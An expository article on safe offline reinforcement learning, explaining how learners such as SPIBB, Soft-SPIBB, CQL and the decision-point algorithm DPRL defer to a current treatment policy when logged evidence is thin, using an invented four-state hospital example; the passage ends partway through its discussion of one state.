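# Deferring to the current policy when improvement cannot be certified: abstention and defer options in safe reinforcement learning

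## What deferring to the current policy means

A hospital has records of how its doctors treated past patients and how those patients fared. It wants to use them to derive a better rule for choosing treatments, without risking a worse one. In offline (or batch) reinforcement learning, a program called the learner works out such a rule from a fixed set of records, without trying anything on new patients. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) points out that the outcome of a treatment may take years to assess, so a bad new rule can stay in force for a long time. One protection is to let the learner leave the decision to the hospital's current practice where the records contain too little evidence to show that a change would help.

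### Vocabulary

A *state* is what the record contains about a patient when the doctor makes a decision, and an *action* is what the doctor can do then, such as giving one of two drugs. Each action brings a *reward*, a number for how well things went. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from that decision on, each multiplied by a *discount factor* γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) once for every step of delay, so that later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward two steps away is multiplied by 0.81.

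A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The *current policy*, also called the behaviour, baseline or status quo policy, is how the doctors decide now. Researchers usually assume that it produced the *logged data*, the records of states, actions and rewards that the learner works from.

The *value* V(s) of a policy is the expected return from following it starting in state s. The *action-value* Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The *advantage* of the action is Q(s, a) − V(s), where both terms are calculated for the current policy. A positive advantage means that taking the action once and then returning to the current policy has a higher expected return than following the current policy throughout.

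### Four kinds of patient

In the following invented example, a hospital has treated 2,000 patients, each in one of four states. Each patient received either the usual treatment (treatment 1) or the alternative (treatment 2), and the treatment either succeeded (reward 1) or failed (reward 0). Because there is only one step, no discounting is needed and a value is a success rate.

| State | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 | Current policy | Estimated advantage of treatment 2 |
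|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 480 of 800 (0.60) | 144 of 200 (0.72) | 624 of 1,000 (0.624) | +0.096 |
| B | 145 of 290 (0.50) | 8 of 10 (0.80) | 153 of 300 (0.51) | +0.290 |
| C | 12 of 30 (0.40) | 15 of 30 (0.50) | 27 of 60 (0.45) | +0.050 |
| D | 420 of 600 (0.70) | 22 of 40 (0.55) | 442 of 640 (0.691) | −0.141 |

The current policy is a mixture of treatments, because one patient in five in state A already gets treatment 2. An action's advantage is measured against that mixture, not against treatment 1. In state D, treatment 1 therefore has a small positive advantage, about 0.009, because 40 of the 640 patients there got the treatment with the poorer record.

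A learner with no option to defer would choose the treatment with the best average in each state, which is treatment 2 in A, B and C and treatment 1 in D. If the table's averages were accurate, the hospital's overall success rate would rise from 0.623 to 0.719. About 45% of that gain comes from state B, where the evidence for treatment 2 comes from only ten patients. If treatment 2 worked half the time there, no better than treatment 1, there would still be about a one in eighteen chance of seeing eight or more successes in ten patients. The exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 0.44 to 0.97. In state A, by contrast, the gap between the treatments is more than three standard errors.

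Choosing the option with the highest estimate adds its own bias. If two treatments each succeed exactly half the time and each is tried on ten patients, the higher of the two observed success rates will average 0.59, though neither treatment's true rate is above 0.50. With ten such treatments, the chance that at least one shows eight or more successes is 43%. In general, for any set of noisy estimates X, the expected value of the largest estimate is at least as high as the largest true mean (E[max X] ≥ max E[X]).

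*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls this overestimation "maximization bias" or the "optimizer's curse". In its example, a program can stop with a reward of 0 or move on to a state with many actions, whose rewards scatter around −0.1 with a standard deviation of 1. Moving on is worse, but a learner may prefer it because the rewards it has seen for at least one of the many actions are likely to have averaged above 0 by chance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) found that the overestimation grows with the number of actions when every action has the same true value.

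This problem is not specific to machine learning. *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning* (2022) traces it back to work on order statistics in 1961, and *Self-correcting Q-Learning* (2020) lists economics and auctions among the fields that have studied it. In 2010, Hado van Hasselt proposed a remedy that uses one set of estimates to pick the action and a separate set to value it. This removes the upward bias, though according to *Self-correcting Q-Learning* it can introduce a downward one. It cannot supply evidence that the records lack, and splitting the ten patients of state B into two groups of five leaves fewer patients behind each estimate.

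### Safe policy improvement

What the hospital wants has a standard formal statement. Write ρ for the overall value of a policy, which in the example is its success rate over the hospital's whole mix of patients. *Safe policy improvement* means finding a new policy such that

Pr[ ρ(new policy) ≥ ρ(current policy) − ζ ] ≥ 1 − δ

Here ζ is an allowance for how much worse the new policy may be, and δ is the accepted probability of exceeding it. Suppose the current policy's true success rate is 62.3%. With ζ = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, the hospital accepts any new policy that succeeds at least 60.3% of the time, and tolerates a 5% risk of getting one below that. The criterion is therefore looser than the word "improvement" suggests. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) call ζ a slack parameter in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, and note that a policy can meet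 the criterion without being any better than the current one.

Galesloot and colleagues treat the true environment as fixed, so the probability is over the sets of records the hospital could have collected, not over patients. If the hospital repeatedly collected 2,000 records and ran the learner on each set, at most one set in twenty would lead to a policy that falls short by more than ζ. Laroche and colleagues start from a Bayesian version, in which the data are fixed and the probability is over the environments that could have produced them.

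Either way, the criterion applies to the average over the whole hospital. Suppose treatment 2's true success rate is 72% in state A but only 40% in state B. Switching both states to treatment 2 would still raise the overall success rate by about 0.03, because A has more than three times as many patients as B. The new policy would count as an improvement even though patients in B did worse.

Laroche and colleagues give a formula for how many observations of every action in every state are enough to meet the criterion without deferring anywhere. For four states, two treatments, single-step decisions with rewards between 0 and 1, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 6,800 patients per treatment per state. The largest cell in the table has 800. The formula covers the worst case, and fewer patients may be enough in practice, but Galesloot and colleagues also describe the amount of data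 needed for a tight guarantee as prohibitive.

Keeping the current policy, on the other hand, always meets the criterion, whatever the data and even with ζ = 0, because no policy is worse than itself. So a learner always has a safe option. The remaining question is how much of the current policy to keep.

### How much to decline at once

A learner can decline the *whole policy*. It proposes a complete new policy, the hospital tests it, and if the test fails, the hospital keeps its current policy. Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026) use such a test in *Policy Learning with Abstention*. They compute a lower confidence bound on the improvement, a value that the true improvement exceeds with a stated probability, and accept the new policy only if the bound is above zero. Used alone, such a test accepts or rejects the changes in all four states together. The hospital may therefore adopt the doubtful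 switch in B because the switch in A is well supported, or reject both because of the noise from B.

Declining *a state* avoids that. The learner prescribes treatment 2 in A and leaves B to the doctors. By the table's averages, switching in A alone gains 0.048, half the estimated gain of the best-average policy, and this estimate is based on a thousand patients. The algorithm in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) returns DEFER in states like B. Sawarni and colleagues also decide state by state before they run their test. Their learner *abstains*, which means that it outputs a special symbol instead of a decision. Abstaining becomes *deferring* when the current policy makes the decision instead.

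The smallest unit of deferral is *an action's probability*. Laroche and colleagues keep the current policy's probability for any action with too few observations in a state, and let the learner redistribute the rest. In state B this changes nothing, because treatment 2 keeps its 3.3% and the remaining 96.7% can only go to treatment 1. With three treatments, the policy can defer on one and still change the others. If the doctors give the treatments to 50%, 40% and 10% of patients, and only the 10% treatment has too few observations, the new policy still gives that one to 10% and moves the other 90% to whichever of the two well-observed treatments looks better. A doctor who receives the policy's output gets a treatment every time, with no sign of whether its probability was based on evidence or copied from the current policy.

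### Chow's reject option

The idea of letting a program withhold its answer comes from classification, where the task is to assign a label to an input, such as naming a printed letter. Most accounts begin with C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), though *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) begins with his 1957 paper. In *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, Hellman and Raviv (1970) state the rule that an input is rejected if the probability of its most likely label, given that input, is below a threshold t. The choice of t depends on how much worse an error is than a rejection. Raising t leads to more rejections and fewer errors.

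*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two labels, an error cost of 1 and a rejection cost of 0.2. The classifier answers only when one label has a probability above 0.8. If the more likely label has a probability of 0.7, answering has an expected cost of 0.3, which is higher than the rejection cost.

The penalty for rejecting a case can be hard to set, especially when errors and rejections are measured in different units. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) compares Chow's version, which needs this penalty, with two that don't. One answers as often as possible while keeping the error on answered cases under a limit. The other minimizes that error while answering at least a given share of cases. The paper proves that all three lead to the same kind of rule, which rejects an input when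 its expected loss is above a cut-off.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for rejecting. One is ambiguity, where the model cannot recover the right answer in some region and more data may not help. The other is novelty, where an input is unlike anything in the training data. Treatment 2 in state B is closer to novelty. Chow's rule also assumes that the probabilities are correct, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when they contain estimation errors, as they certainly do in B.

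A classifier's training example comes with its correct label, so anyone can check how a different classifier would have scored on it, but a patient who received treatment 1 has no recorded outcome under treatment 2. Sawarni and colleagues call this the main obstacle to carrying abstention over from classification. One workaround is to weight each observed outcome by the inverse of the probability that the patient would receive the treatment they got. In state B, each patient on treatment 2 then counts as thirty patients, and changing one of the ten outcomes shifts the estimated success rate by 0.1.

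The weighting is also valid only if, among patients in the same recorded state, the doctors' choice of treatment was unrelated to how well a patient would have done on either one. If the doctors saved treatment 2 for the sturdier patients in B, the 8 out of 10 is partly due to those patients' sturdiness.

Deferring to the current policy also differs from Chow's reject option in its purpose. Chow's classifier may rightly reject an input even when its probabilities are exact, but a learner defers to the current policy only because its values are estimates. The current policy's value in a state is a weighted average of its action-values there, so the best action is always at least as good as following the policy, and a learner with exact values would never gain by deferring.

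### Current practice, experts and harm

That argument fails if the person who takes over knows something that the record leaves out. A specialist who examines the patient may beat every fixed choice of treatment for that state. Hendrickx and colleagues have such a person in mind when they suggest passing rejected cases to a human expert, and Sawarni and colleagues speak of deferring to "a safe default or an expert" in one breath. The two options promise different results. Deferring to the current policy in state B means carrying on as before, with an expected success rate of about 0.51, and the logged data support that figure. Calling in a better-informed specialist might do better, but the logged data contain no estimate of how much, unless that specialist made the logged decisions. Anyone who credits deferral with an expert's success rate when the patient in fact returns to ordinary practice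 has counted a gain that nobody will receive. (Deferral to human experts in operation has problems of its own, which come later.)

Being the default does not make ordinary practice safe either. Sharma and colleagues allow for experts who make systematic errors, and Galesloot and colleagues stress that the method of Laroche and colleagues depends on a current policy that is already safe, because the learner will leave parts of it unchanged. "Safe" in safe policy improvement means "not much worse than now". In state C, the current success rate is 45%. In state D, 40 patients received a treatment that succeeded 55% of the time, while the other treatment succeeded 70% of the time. If those averages are right, about six more of these patients would have been treated successfully with the other treatment, and a learner that defers in D lets the practice continue. A hospital that wants a minimum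 standard has to specify separately which outcomes it will not accept. Galesloot and colleagues do this by marking certain states as unsafe and barring actions that carry too high a risk of reaching them.

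## Methods that keep current behaviour without a defer signal

The method of Laroche and colleagues, called SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping), defers on single actions. The learner

1. counts how often each action occurs in each state, and marks every state-action pair with fewer than N∧ observations (N∧ is the *count threshold*);
2. copies the current policy's probability for each marked pair;
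3. gives all the remaining probability in a state to the unmarked action with the highest estimated value;
4. re-estimates the values under the resulting policy and returns to step 3, until the policy stops changing.

Step 4 matters when patients come back, because finding a better treatment for the follow-up visit makes any first treatment that leads to that visit more valuable. Laroche and colleagues prove that, under a model estimated from the data, the loop ends at the best policy among those that keep the copied probabilities. In the hospital example, each patient gets one treatment, so one pass is enough.

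With N∧ = 50, both treatments have enough patients in state A, and the learner gives all the probability to treatment 2. It changes nothing in B, where treatment 2 has only ten patients. In C both treatments have thirty patients, so the learner copies both of the doctors' probabilities. In D treatment 2 has forty patients, so it keeps its 6.3%. The new policy therefore differs from the doctors' only in A.

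The rule has a drawback in state D, where the learner may not reduce the probability of treatment 2 even though it looks worse, because forty patients are too few to justify a change in either direction. A variant, Π≤b-SPIBB, relaxes the rule by allowing the probability of a marked action to be lowered but never raised. In D, it moves the 6.3% from treatment 2 to treatment 1. B stays the same because treatment 2 looks better there and the variant may not increase it. C also stays the same because neither treatment may go above 50% and the two must add up to 100%.

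The two versions differ more visibly when there are more actions. In an example from the paper, four actions have estimated values of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the current policy takes them 10%, 40%, 30% and 20% of the time. The actions valued at 1 and 4 have too few observations. SPIBB keeps the current probabilities of those two actions and puts the other 70% on the action valued at 3. The variant also moves the 10% from the action valued at 1 to the action valued at 3. Both versions keep the action valued at 4 at 20%, even though it has the highest estimate.

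SPIBB has a proven bound on how much worse than the current policy it can be (the size of the bound is covered later, with the decision-point guarantee). The variant has no such proof, but Laroche and colleagues found it safer and better in most of their tests. They attribute this to the current policy's tendency to choose better-than-average actions. For example, an action that competent doctors rarely choose is usually a poor one, so cutting it on weak evidence is usually right. When Laroche and colleagues collected the data with a random policy instead, the advantage disappeared.

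Their broadest test used randomly generated environments with 50 states and four actions, each leading to one of four next states, and a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. They built current policies of varying quality and repeated the experiment 100,000 times with fresh data. When the current policy was 90% of the way from random to optimal, only SPIBB and its variant stayed safe in the worst 1% of runs. When it was 10% of the way, a learner with no protection was safer than both and did better on average, because almost any change was an improvement.

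### An error budget in place of a cut-off

A threshold treats 49 patients and 51 patients as different kinds of evidence. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace it with a budget. Write π for the new policy and π_b for the current one. In every state s, the new policy must satisfy

Σₐ e(s, a) · |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε

where e(s, a) measures how uncertain the value of action a is, and ε is the budget. Moving probability to or from a well-observed action uses little of it. One choice of e is √((2/N) · ln(2·|S|·|A|/δ)), with N the number of observations of the pair and |S| and |A| the numbers of states and actions. For the hospital, with δ = 0.05, this comes to about 3.4/√N.

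In state A, that gives 0.12 for treatment 1 and 0.24 for treatment 2. Moving the remaining 80% of patients to treatment 2 comes to 0.8 × (0.12 + 0.24) = 0.29, which is within the limit of ε = 0.3, so the learner can make the whole switch. The same limit allows treatment 2 to rise from 3.3% to 27% in B and from 50% to 74% in C. In D, dropping treatment 2 altogether comes to only 0.04. Soft-SPIBB therefore changes the policy in all four states, though only partway in B and C, whereas SPIBB changed it in one.

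Nadjahi and colleagues give an exact algorithm, which solves a linear program in each state, and a faster approximate one. The approximate algorithm moves probability from the lowest-value action to the action that gains the most value per unit of error, until the budget runs out. SPIBB is a special case in which e is infinite for marked pairs and ε/2 for the rest.

### The flaw in the safety proof

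Nadjahi and colleagues gave two theorems. The first covers policies that keep within the budget and look at least as good as the current policy in every state, judged by the current policy's action-values. Their algorithms meet the second condition if they stop after one round of improvement, but not if they continue. The other theorem drops that condition and instead assumes that uncertainty doesn't grow too fast along a patient's path, meaning that the average uncertainty of the next state-action pair must be less than 1/γ times that of the present one.

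*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) showed that this assumption fails in very simple cases. Suppose 100 patients receive an action that leads to one of two next states with equal chance, so about 50 reach each. Since uncertainty falls with the square root of the count, it is √2 ≈ 1.41 times as high after the step as before. With γ = 0.95, the assumption allows a factor of only 1.05. Two next states are enough to break it for any γ above 0.707, and an uneven split or more next states make the average worse. On the random environments that Nadjahi and colleagues had used, Scholl and colleagues found no discount factor above 0.6 for which the assumption held throughout.

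This removes the proof, but the good test results still stand. A learner that runs several rounds may still be safe in practice, but nobody has shown that it must be.

Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB ("Adv" for advantageous) repairs this by enforcing the first theorem's condition. In every round, it checks that the new policy looks no worse than the current one in each state. Scholl and colleagues also had to change how the learner estimates the values for this check. The original proof applied Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error of an average of independent observations, to values calculated from an estimated model, which are not such an average. The corrected version uses the average return that followed each action in the log. It requires those returns to be independent, and they are not if the same patient passes through a state twice and contributes two overlapping returns.

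With these changes, the probability is at least 1 − δ that the new policy loses no more than εG/(1 − γ) in any state, where G is the largest possible absolute return. In the one-step hospital example, the loss limit is ε, so the budget of 0.3 allows a loss of 30 percentage points. A hospital that tolerates a loss of only two points needs ε = 0.02. The learner may then raise the use of treatment 2 in state A, its best-supported change, from 20% to at most 26%.

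The benchmarks used much looser settings. Scholl and colleagues chose δ = 1 and ε between 0.5 and 2 for the Soft-SPIBB family because those values performed best, but at δ = 1 the theorem guarantees its result only with probability at least zero. They separately tested how much data a meaningful bound needs and describe the amounts as huge. Their best performer in the SPIBB family was again a version without a proof, Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, which counts only increases in an action's probability against the budget. The good scores therefore came from algorithms without a proof or from settings too loose for a meaningful guarantee.

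### Copying a policy that nobody wrote down

SPIBB copies action probabilities from the current policy, so it requires those probabilities, which are rarely published for doctors' decisions. Sharma and colleagues, who wrote the decision-point paper, object that SPIBB's guarantee requires the true current policy. But Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, prove a bound for a policy estimated from the log.

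The objection is correct about the original theorem. Laroche and colleagues assume that the learner is given the current policy, and they require in a footnote to their proof that the same policy generated the data.

Simão and colleagues replace it with observed frequencies: 10 of 300 patients in B received treatment 2, so the estimate is 3.3%. They assume finitely many states and independently sampled trajectories, a trajectory being one patient's whole course. If a method with the true policy has allowance ζ and error probability δ, then with the estimated policy the error probability rises to δ + 2δ′, and the allowance becomes

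ζ + (2R/(1 − γ)) · √((3·|S|·|A| + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / (2N))

R is the largest absolute reward, N is now the number of trajectories, and δ′ is an additional error probability for estimating the current policy. For the hospital's 2,000 patients with δ′ = 0.0125, the added term is about 0.20. Reducing it to 0.02 would take about 208,000 patients. Changing N∧ cannot reduce it, because it comes from not knowing what the doctors do.

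The actual damage is likely to be much smaller. If the doctors' true rate in B is 5% and the learner copies 3.3%, the success rate there can shift by at most 1.7 points. The proof also has weaknesses. It applies the original guarantee to the estimated policy as if that policy could have generated the data, although the estimate was chosen after seeing the data. It gives a verbal argument rather than a derivation that the dependence between the estimate and the data can only help. It also assumes that the underlying method is safe, so its extension to Soft-SPIBB inherits the flaw that Scholl and colleagues found two years later.

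A bound exists for the estimated policy, but it is weaker and relies on two informal steps. A learner that defers to the doctors avoids this problem, because they can carry on without anyone writing down their action probabilities. An estimate of their policy is needed only when a program has to act in their place.

Simão and colleagues tested both cases on a simulated helicopter that has to reach the far corner of a field. The helicopter has nine possible thrusts and receives a final reward between −1 and 10. They trained each method on 1,000 datasets. The estimated policy in the table is a neural network trained to predict the logged actions.

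| Method | Mean reward, 3,000 transitions | Runs above the current policy | Mean reward, 10,000 transitions | Runs above the current policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 2.27 | – | 2.27 | – |
| SPIBB, true policy | 2.85 | 92.8% | 3.34 | 99.2% |
| SPIBB, estimated policy | 2.29 | 58.2% | 2.97 | 97.3% |
| Soft-SPIBB, true policy | 2.99 | 99.0% | 3.54 | 100% |
| Soft-SPIBB, estimated policy | 2.48 | 76.0% | 3.30 | 99.6% |
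| Reward penalty (RaMDP) | 0.37 | 0.6% | 3.16 | 87.6% |
| No protection (Double-DQN) | −0.77 | 0.1% | 0.25 | 7.6% |

Using an estimated policy removes most of SPIBB's gain when there is little data, but much less of it with 10,000 transitions. With that much data, the reward penalty (described below) has a higher mean than SPIBB with an estimated policy, but its result at the first percentile is 0.23, against 2.15 for SPIBB. The count thresholds were only 3 for the larger datasets and 1 for the smaller. States here are continuous, so the counts add up similar observations and need not be whole numbers. The results are impressive, but the theorems do not explain them at such low thresholds.

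### Shielding the policy that SPIBB falls back on

Galesloot and colleagues bar risky actions with a filter called a *shield*, which runs before SPIBB. The user supplies a list of unsafe states, a list of target states and a map of which transitions are possible. The method uses the log to compute an interval for the probability of each transition. For each action, it then calculates the highest probability, within those intervals, of failing to reach a target safely, assuming the best available actions are taken afterwards. The shield bars an action if this probability is above a limit.

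The method also shields the current policy, spreading the probability of each barred action evenly over the allowed ones. SPIBB falls back on this shielded policy rather than on what the doctors do now, so its guarantee of improvement is relative to the shielded policy.

A shield avoids an action when evidence is missing, whereas SPIBB leaves the action's probability unchanged, and the hospital example shows how far the results can differ. Suppose a failed treatment counts as unsafe, and the shield bars any treatment that might fail more than 65% of the time. Under the paper's interval formula, with a 10% error probability for the whole table, ten patients are too few to rule out a 74% failure rate for treatment 2 in B, so the shield bars it despite its eight successes. It also bars treatment 2 in D. In C neither treatment passes, and in that situation the paper keeps the action closest to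 the limit, along with any others within a small margin. With a margin of 0.05, only treatment 2 remains, so all sixty patients in C switch to it, although SPIBB made no change on the same evidence.

In tests on four simulated tasks, with 1,000 runs each, shielding mostly improved both the average and the worst results, especially with small datasets. In the largest task, a simplified Pacman game with 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs beat the average unshielded run at every dataset size. The current policies in these tests chose at random half the time, and in one task 95% of the time, so a shield had more to correct than it would in a competent hospital. Galesloot and colleagues also report that in some tasks the shielded policy got worse as the data grew, because narrower intervals let more actions past a fixed limit, including some that the wider intervals had excluded.

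### Lowering the value of uncertain actions

The methods described so far restrict which policies the learner may choose. Scholl and colleagues contrast them with methods that allow any policy but lower the estimated value of uncertain actions, an approach usually called *pessimism*.

The simplest method is RaMDP (reward-adjusted Markov decision process), which subtracts κ/√N from the reward of each action, where κ sets the strength of the penalty. With κ = 2, the reward in state B drops from 0.80 to 0.17 for treatment 2 and from 0.50 to 0.38 for treatment 1, so the learner chooses treatment 1. In A it still chooses treatment 2. In C both treatments have thirty patients and lose the same amount, so treatment 2 stays 0.10 ahead whatever κ is, and the learner moves everyone in C to treatment 2.

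The right κ is also hard to guess. On a small grid task, Laroche and colleagues found that 0.003 worked very well, 0.002 performed like having no protection, and 0.004 could make the learner stay where data were plentiful instead of pursuing the goal. Scholl and colleagues chose 0.05 for one benchmark and 2 for another. At 0.05, the penalty on treatment 2 in B would be 0.016, far too small to matter.

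A harsher rule gives rarely seen actions the worst possible value. Scholl and colleagues test a version called R-MIN. Pessimistic Q-iteration (PQI), from *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (Liu, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2020), works similarly. PQI estimates how much of the data falls on each state-action pair and counts future value only from pairs above a cut-off. If rewards are never negative, all other pairs are worth zero. A cut-off equal to fifty patients sets treatment 2 to zero in B and D, so the learner uses treatment 1 for everyone there. In C both treatments are worth zero, so the rule gives no basis for choosing between them. PQI thus stays within what the doctors have often done, but it keeps their practice only where they had just one well-observed action.

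Conservative Q-learning (CQL), introduced by Kumar, Zhou and colleagues in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), adds a term to the training objective that pushes down the values of actions the new policy favours and pushes up the values of logged actions. In a table of states, one version amounts to subtracting

α · (π(a|s)/π_b(a|s) − 1)

from each estimate. A policy that always uses treatment 2 would have 4α subtracted from it in state A, where doctors use it for 20% of patients, 29α in B and α in C. The formula contains no patient count. Sample size enters only through the choice of α, which has to be large enough to outweigh the sampling error.

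When there are two treatments and doctors give treatment 2 to a share p of patients, the best compromise changes that share to p + g·p(1 − p)/(2α), kept between 0 and 1, where g is how much higher treatment 2's success rate is. With α = 0.05, treatment 2 goes to 39% of patients in state A, 13% in B, 75% in C and none in D. State C moves furthest towards treatment 2, although A has almost seven times as many patients on that treatment. Raising α moves every state back towards the doctors' shares, including A, where the change is well supported.

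### Scoring the gain instead of the value

All these penalties judge a policy by a cautious estimate of its own value. *Relative* pessimism judges it by a cautious estimate of its gain over the current policy. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) considers every environment that is plausible given the data and looks for the policy with the best worst-case gain:

max over π of min over M of [ρ(π, M) − ρ(π_b, M)]

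where ρ(π, M) is the value of policy π in environment M. The current policy scores exactly zero in every environment, so the learner changes something only if the change comes out ahead even in the least favourable one.

The plausible range for each treatment's success rate here is its exact 95% confidence interval. In A, treatment 1 succeeds at most 63% of the time and treatment 2 at least 65%, so switching to treatment 2 raises the success rate even in the worst case. In B, treatment 2 might succeed only 44% of the time and treatment 1 56%, so using treatment 2 more often could lower the success rate. Using it less often could also lower the rate, because treatment 2 might succeed as much as 97% of the time. The choice with the best worst-case gain is therefore to keep treatment 2 at the doctors' 3.3%. The intervals also overlap in C and D, and neither changes. The result is identical to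 SPIBB's at N∧ = 50, but requires no count threshold. A learner that maximized the worst-case success rate instead of the worst-case gain would compare 23% with 31% in C and switch everyone there.

The learner can solve each state separately when there is one decision per patient, but not when there are several, because the new and current policies must be compared in the same environment, and a transition probability that hurts one may also hurt the other. The 2016 paper proves that the general problem is NP-hard, so an efficient exact algorithm is unlikely to exist, and offers an approximation. Laroche and colleagues left it out of their benchmarks. The approximation assumes that the transition probabilities under the current policy are known without error, and the conservative test it needs to stay safe failed every time they tried it.

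Cheng, Xie and colleagues made the idea usable with neural networks in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which calls the method ATAC. An actor network represents the new policy, and a critic network estimates values. Training adjusts the critic to make the actor's estimated advantage over the logged actions as low as possible while still fitting the data. If the actor imitates the log, that advantage is zero whatever the critic's estimates are, so imitation is always available as a safe choice. When the fit to the data has little weight, the critic can value almost any change below the logged actions, and the actor ends up imitating them. This protection requires an actor network that can represent the current policy.

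### What the output looks like

Applied to the hospital's table, the methods give treatment 2 to the following shares of patients.

| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 20% | 3.3% | 50% | 6.3% |
| SPIBB, N∧ = 50 | 100% | 3.3% | 50% | 6.3% |
| Π≤b-SPIBB, N∧ = 50 | 100% | 3.3% | 50% | 0% |
| Soft-SPIBB, ε = 0.3 | 100% | 27% | 74% | 0% |
| Shielded SPIBB, failure limit 65% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
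| RaMDP, κ = 2 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| PQI, cut-off of 50 patients | 100% | 0% | no preference | 0% |
| CQL, α = 0.05 | 39% | 13% | 75% | 0% |
| Worst-case gain, 95% intervals | 100% | 3.3% | 50% | 6.3% |

None of these rows shows where there was too little evidence. For example, RaMDP gives treatment 2 to nobody in either B or D, but for different reasons. It does so in D because treatment 2 had the poorer record, and in B because only ten patients had tried it, even though eight of them recovered.

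Comparing a row with the current policy helps only a little. An unchanged state may have too few patients, like C under SPIBB, or it may be one where the doctors already give everyone the best treatment and thousands of records confirm it. A changed state may also be poorly supported, as C is in the four rows where it changes. SPIBB keeps a list of marked pairs while it runs, which a hospital could have printed. Soft-SPIBB and CQL have no such list because they shift probability by degrees.

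With neural networks, even comparing a new policy with the current one becomes unreliable, because the learner may have only an estimate of the current policy. In the helicopter test with 10,000 transitions, the network trained to imitate the current policy scored 1.88 on average, while the current policy scored 2.27. Where a new policy differs from such a copy, the difference may be an improvement the learner found or an error in the copy.

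## Deferring state by state: the decision-point algorithm

Decision Points RL (DPRL), an algorithm by Sharma and colleagues, returns either a single action or DEFER for each state. It returns DEFER where there was too little evidence to recommend an action, which leaves the decision to the doctors.

The idea came from research on intensive-care patients with dangerously low blood pressure. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment*, argued that records can support a recommendation only where doctors treat similar patients differently. They trained a similarity measure to predict the doctors' choices. They counted a treatment as valid for a patient if at least 20 sufficiently similar patients had received it, and a patient with more than one valid treatment was at a "decision point". They grouped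 these points into 33 regions and chose a treatment for each. Their follow-up, *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (2022), reduced 102,844 time points to 19 regions and kept to the doctors' usual practice everywhere else.

Neither version checks that a treatment does at least as well in a region as the doctors' current mixture of treatments before recommending it there. DPRL adds that check, and Sharma and colleagues prove a bound, covered in the next section, on how much worse the resulting policy can be than the current one.

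### Two conditions for an action

DPRL allows action a in state s if

n(s, a) ≥ N∧ and Q̂(s, a) ≥ V̂(s)

where n(s, a) is the number of times the action occurs in that state in the log, and Q̂ and V̂ are the estimated action-value and value under the current policy. The second condition means that the action's estimated advantage is not negative. A state with at least one allowed action is a decision point, and every other state returns DEFER. Neither condition uses the doctors' action probabilities.

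With N∧ = 50, the hospital's table gives the following result.

| State | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 patients, but 0.60 is below 0.624 | 200 patients, and 0.72 is above 0.624: allowed | Treatment 2 |
| B | 290 patients, but 0.50 is below 0.51 | Only 10 patients | DEFER |
| C | Only 30 patients | Only 30 patients | DEFER |
| D | 600 patients, and 0.70 is above 0.691: allowed | Only 40 patients, and 0.55 is below 0.691 | Treatment 1 |

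If the table's averages are right, the overall success rate rises from 0.623 to 0.674. State A contributes 0.048 of the gain and state D 0.003.

State B shows why the count alone is not enough. Many patients there received treatment 1, and a rule based only on counts would give it to everyone, as PQI did with its cut-off of fifty. The few patients who now get treatment 2 would lose it, although eight of the ten who received it recovered. V̂ includes those ten patients, so treatment 1 falls slightly below the average and DPRL keeps the doctors' mixture of treatments.

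However, those ten patients have a lot of influence. If only five of them had recovered, the average in B would have been 0.50, treatment 1 would have matched it, and DPRL would have prescribed treatment 1 for all 300 patients. N∧ sets a minimum amount of evidence for the action that DPRL adopts, but not for the other actions in the average. The consequences in B are limited because the switch would affect only one patient in thirty.

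When each patient gets one treatment, at least one action always reaches the state's average. DEFER therefore means that every action that looks at least as good as current practice was given to fewer than N∧ patients. Doctors can't tell from DEFER whether one promising treatment has too few patients, as in B, or all the treatments do, as in C.

DPRL may prescribe current practice at a decision point. Suppose the doctors gave treatment 1 to all 400 patients in some fifth state. The treatment's estimate would equal the state's estimate, both conditions would hold, and DPRL would prescribe what the doctors already do. Under the definition that Zhang and colleagues used, this state is not a decision point, because only one treatment is valid there. With a minimum of fifty patients, their definition would also exclude D and leave A as the only decision point. Because the number of decision points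 may be much larger than the number of changes, a hospital has to compare DPRL's output with current practice to find out how much it would alter.

### The rare treatment in state D

At the same threshold, SPIBB keeps treatment 2 at 6.3% in state D, while DPRL stops it altogether and adopts treatment 1, which most patients there already get. DPRL can stop treatment 2 because it applies the threshold only to the action it adopts, and 600 patients received treatment 1.

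The evidence for this change is weaker than one might expect from 600 patients. The 0.15 gap between the two treatments is only about 1.9 standard errors, because most of its uncertainty comes from the forty patients on treatment 2.

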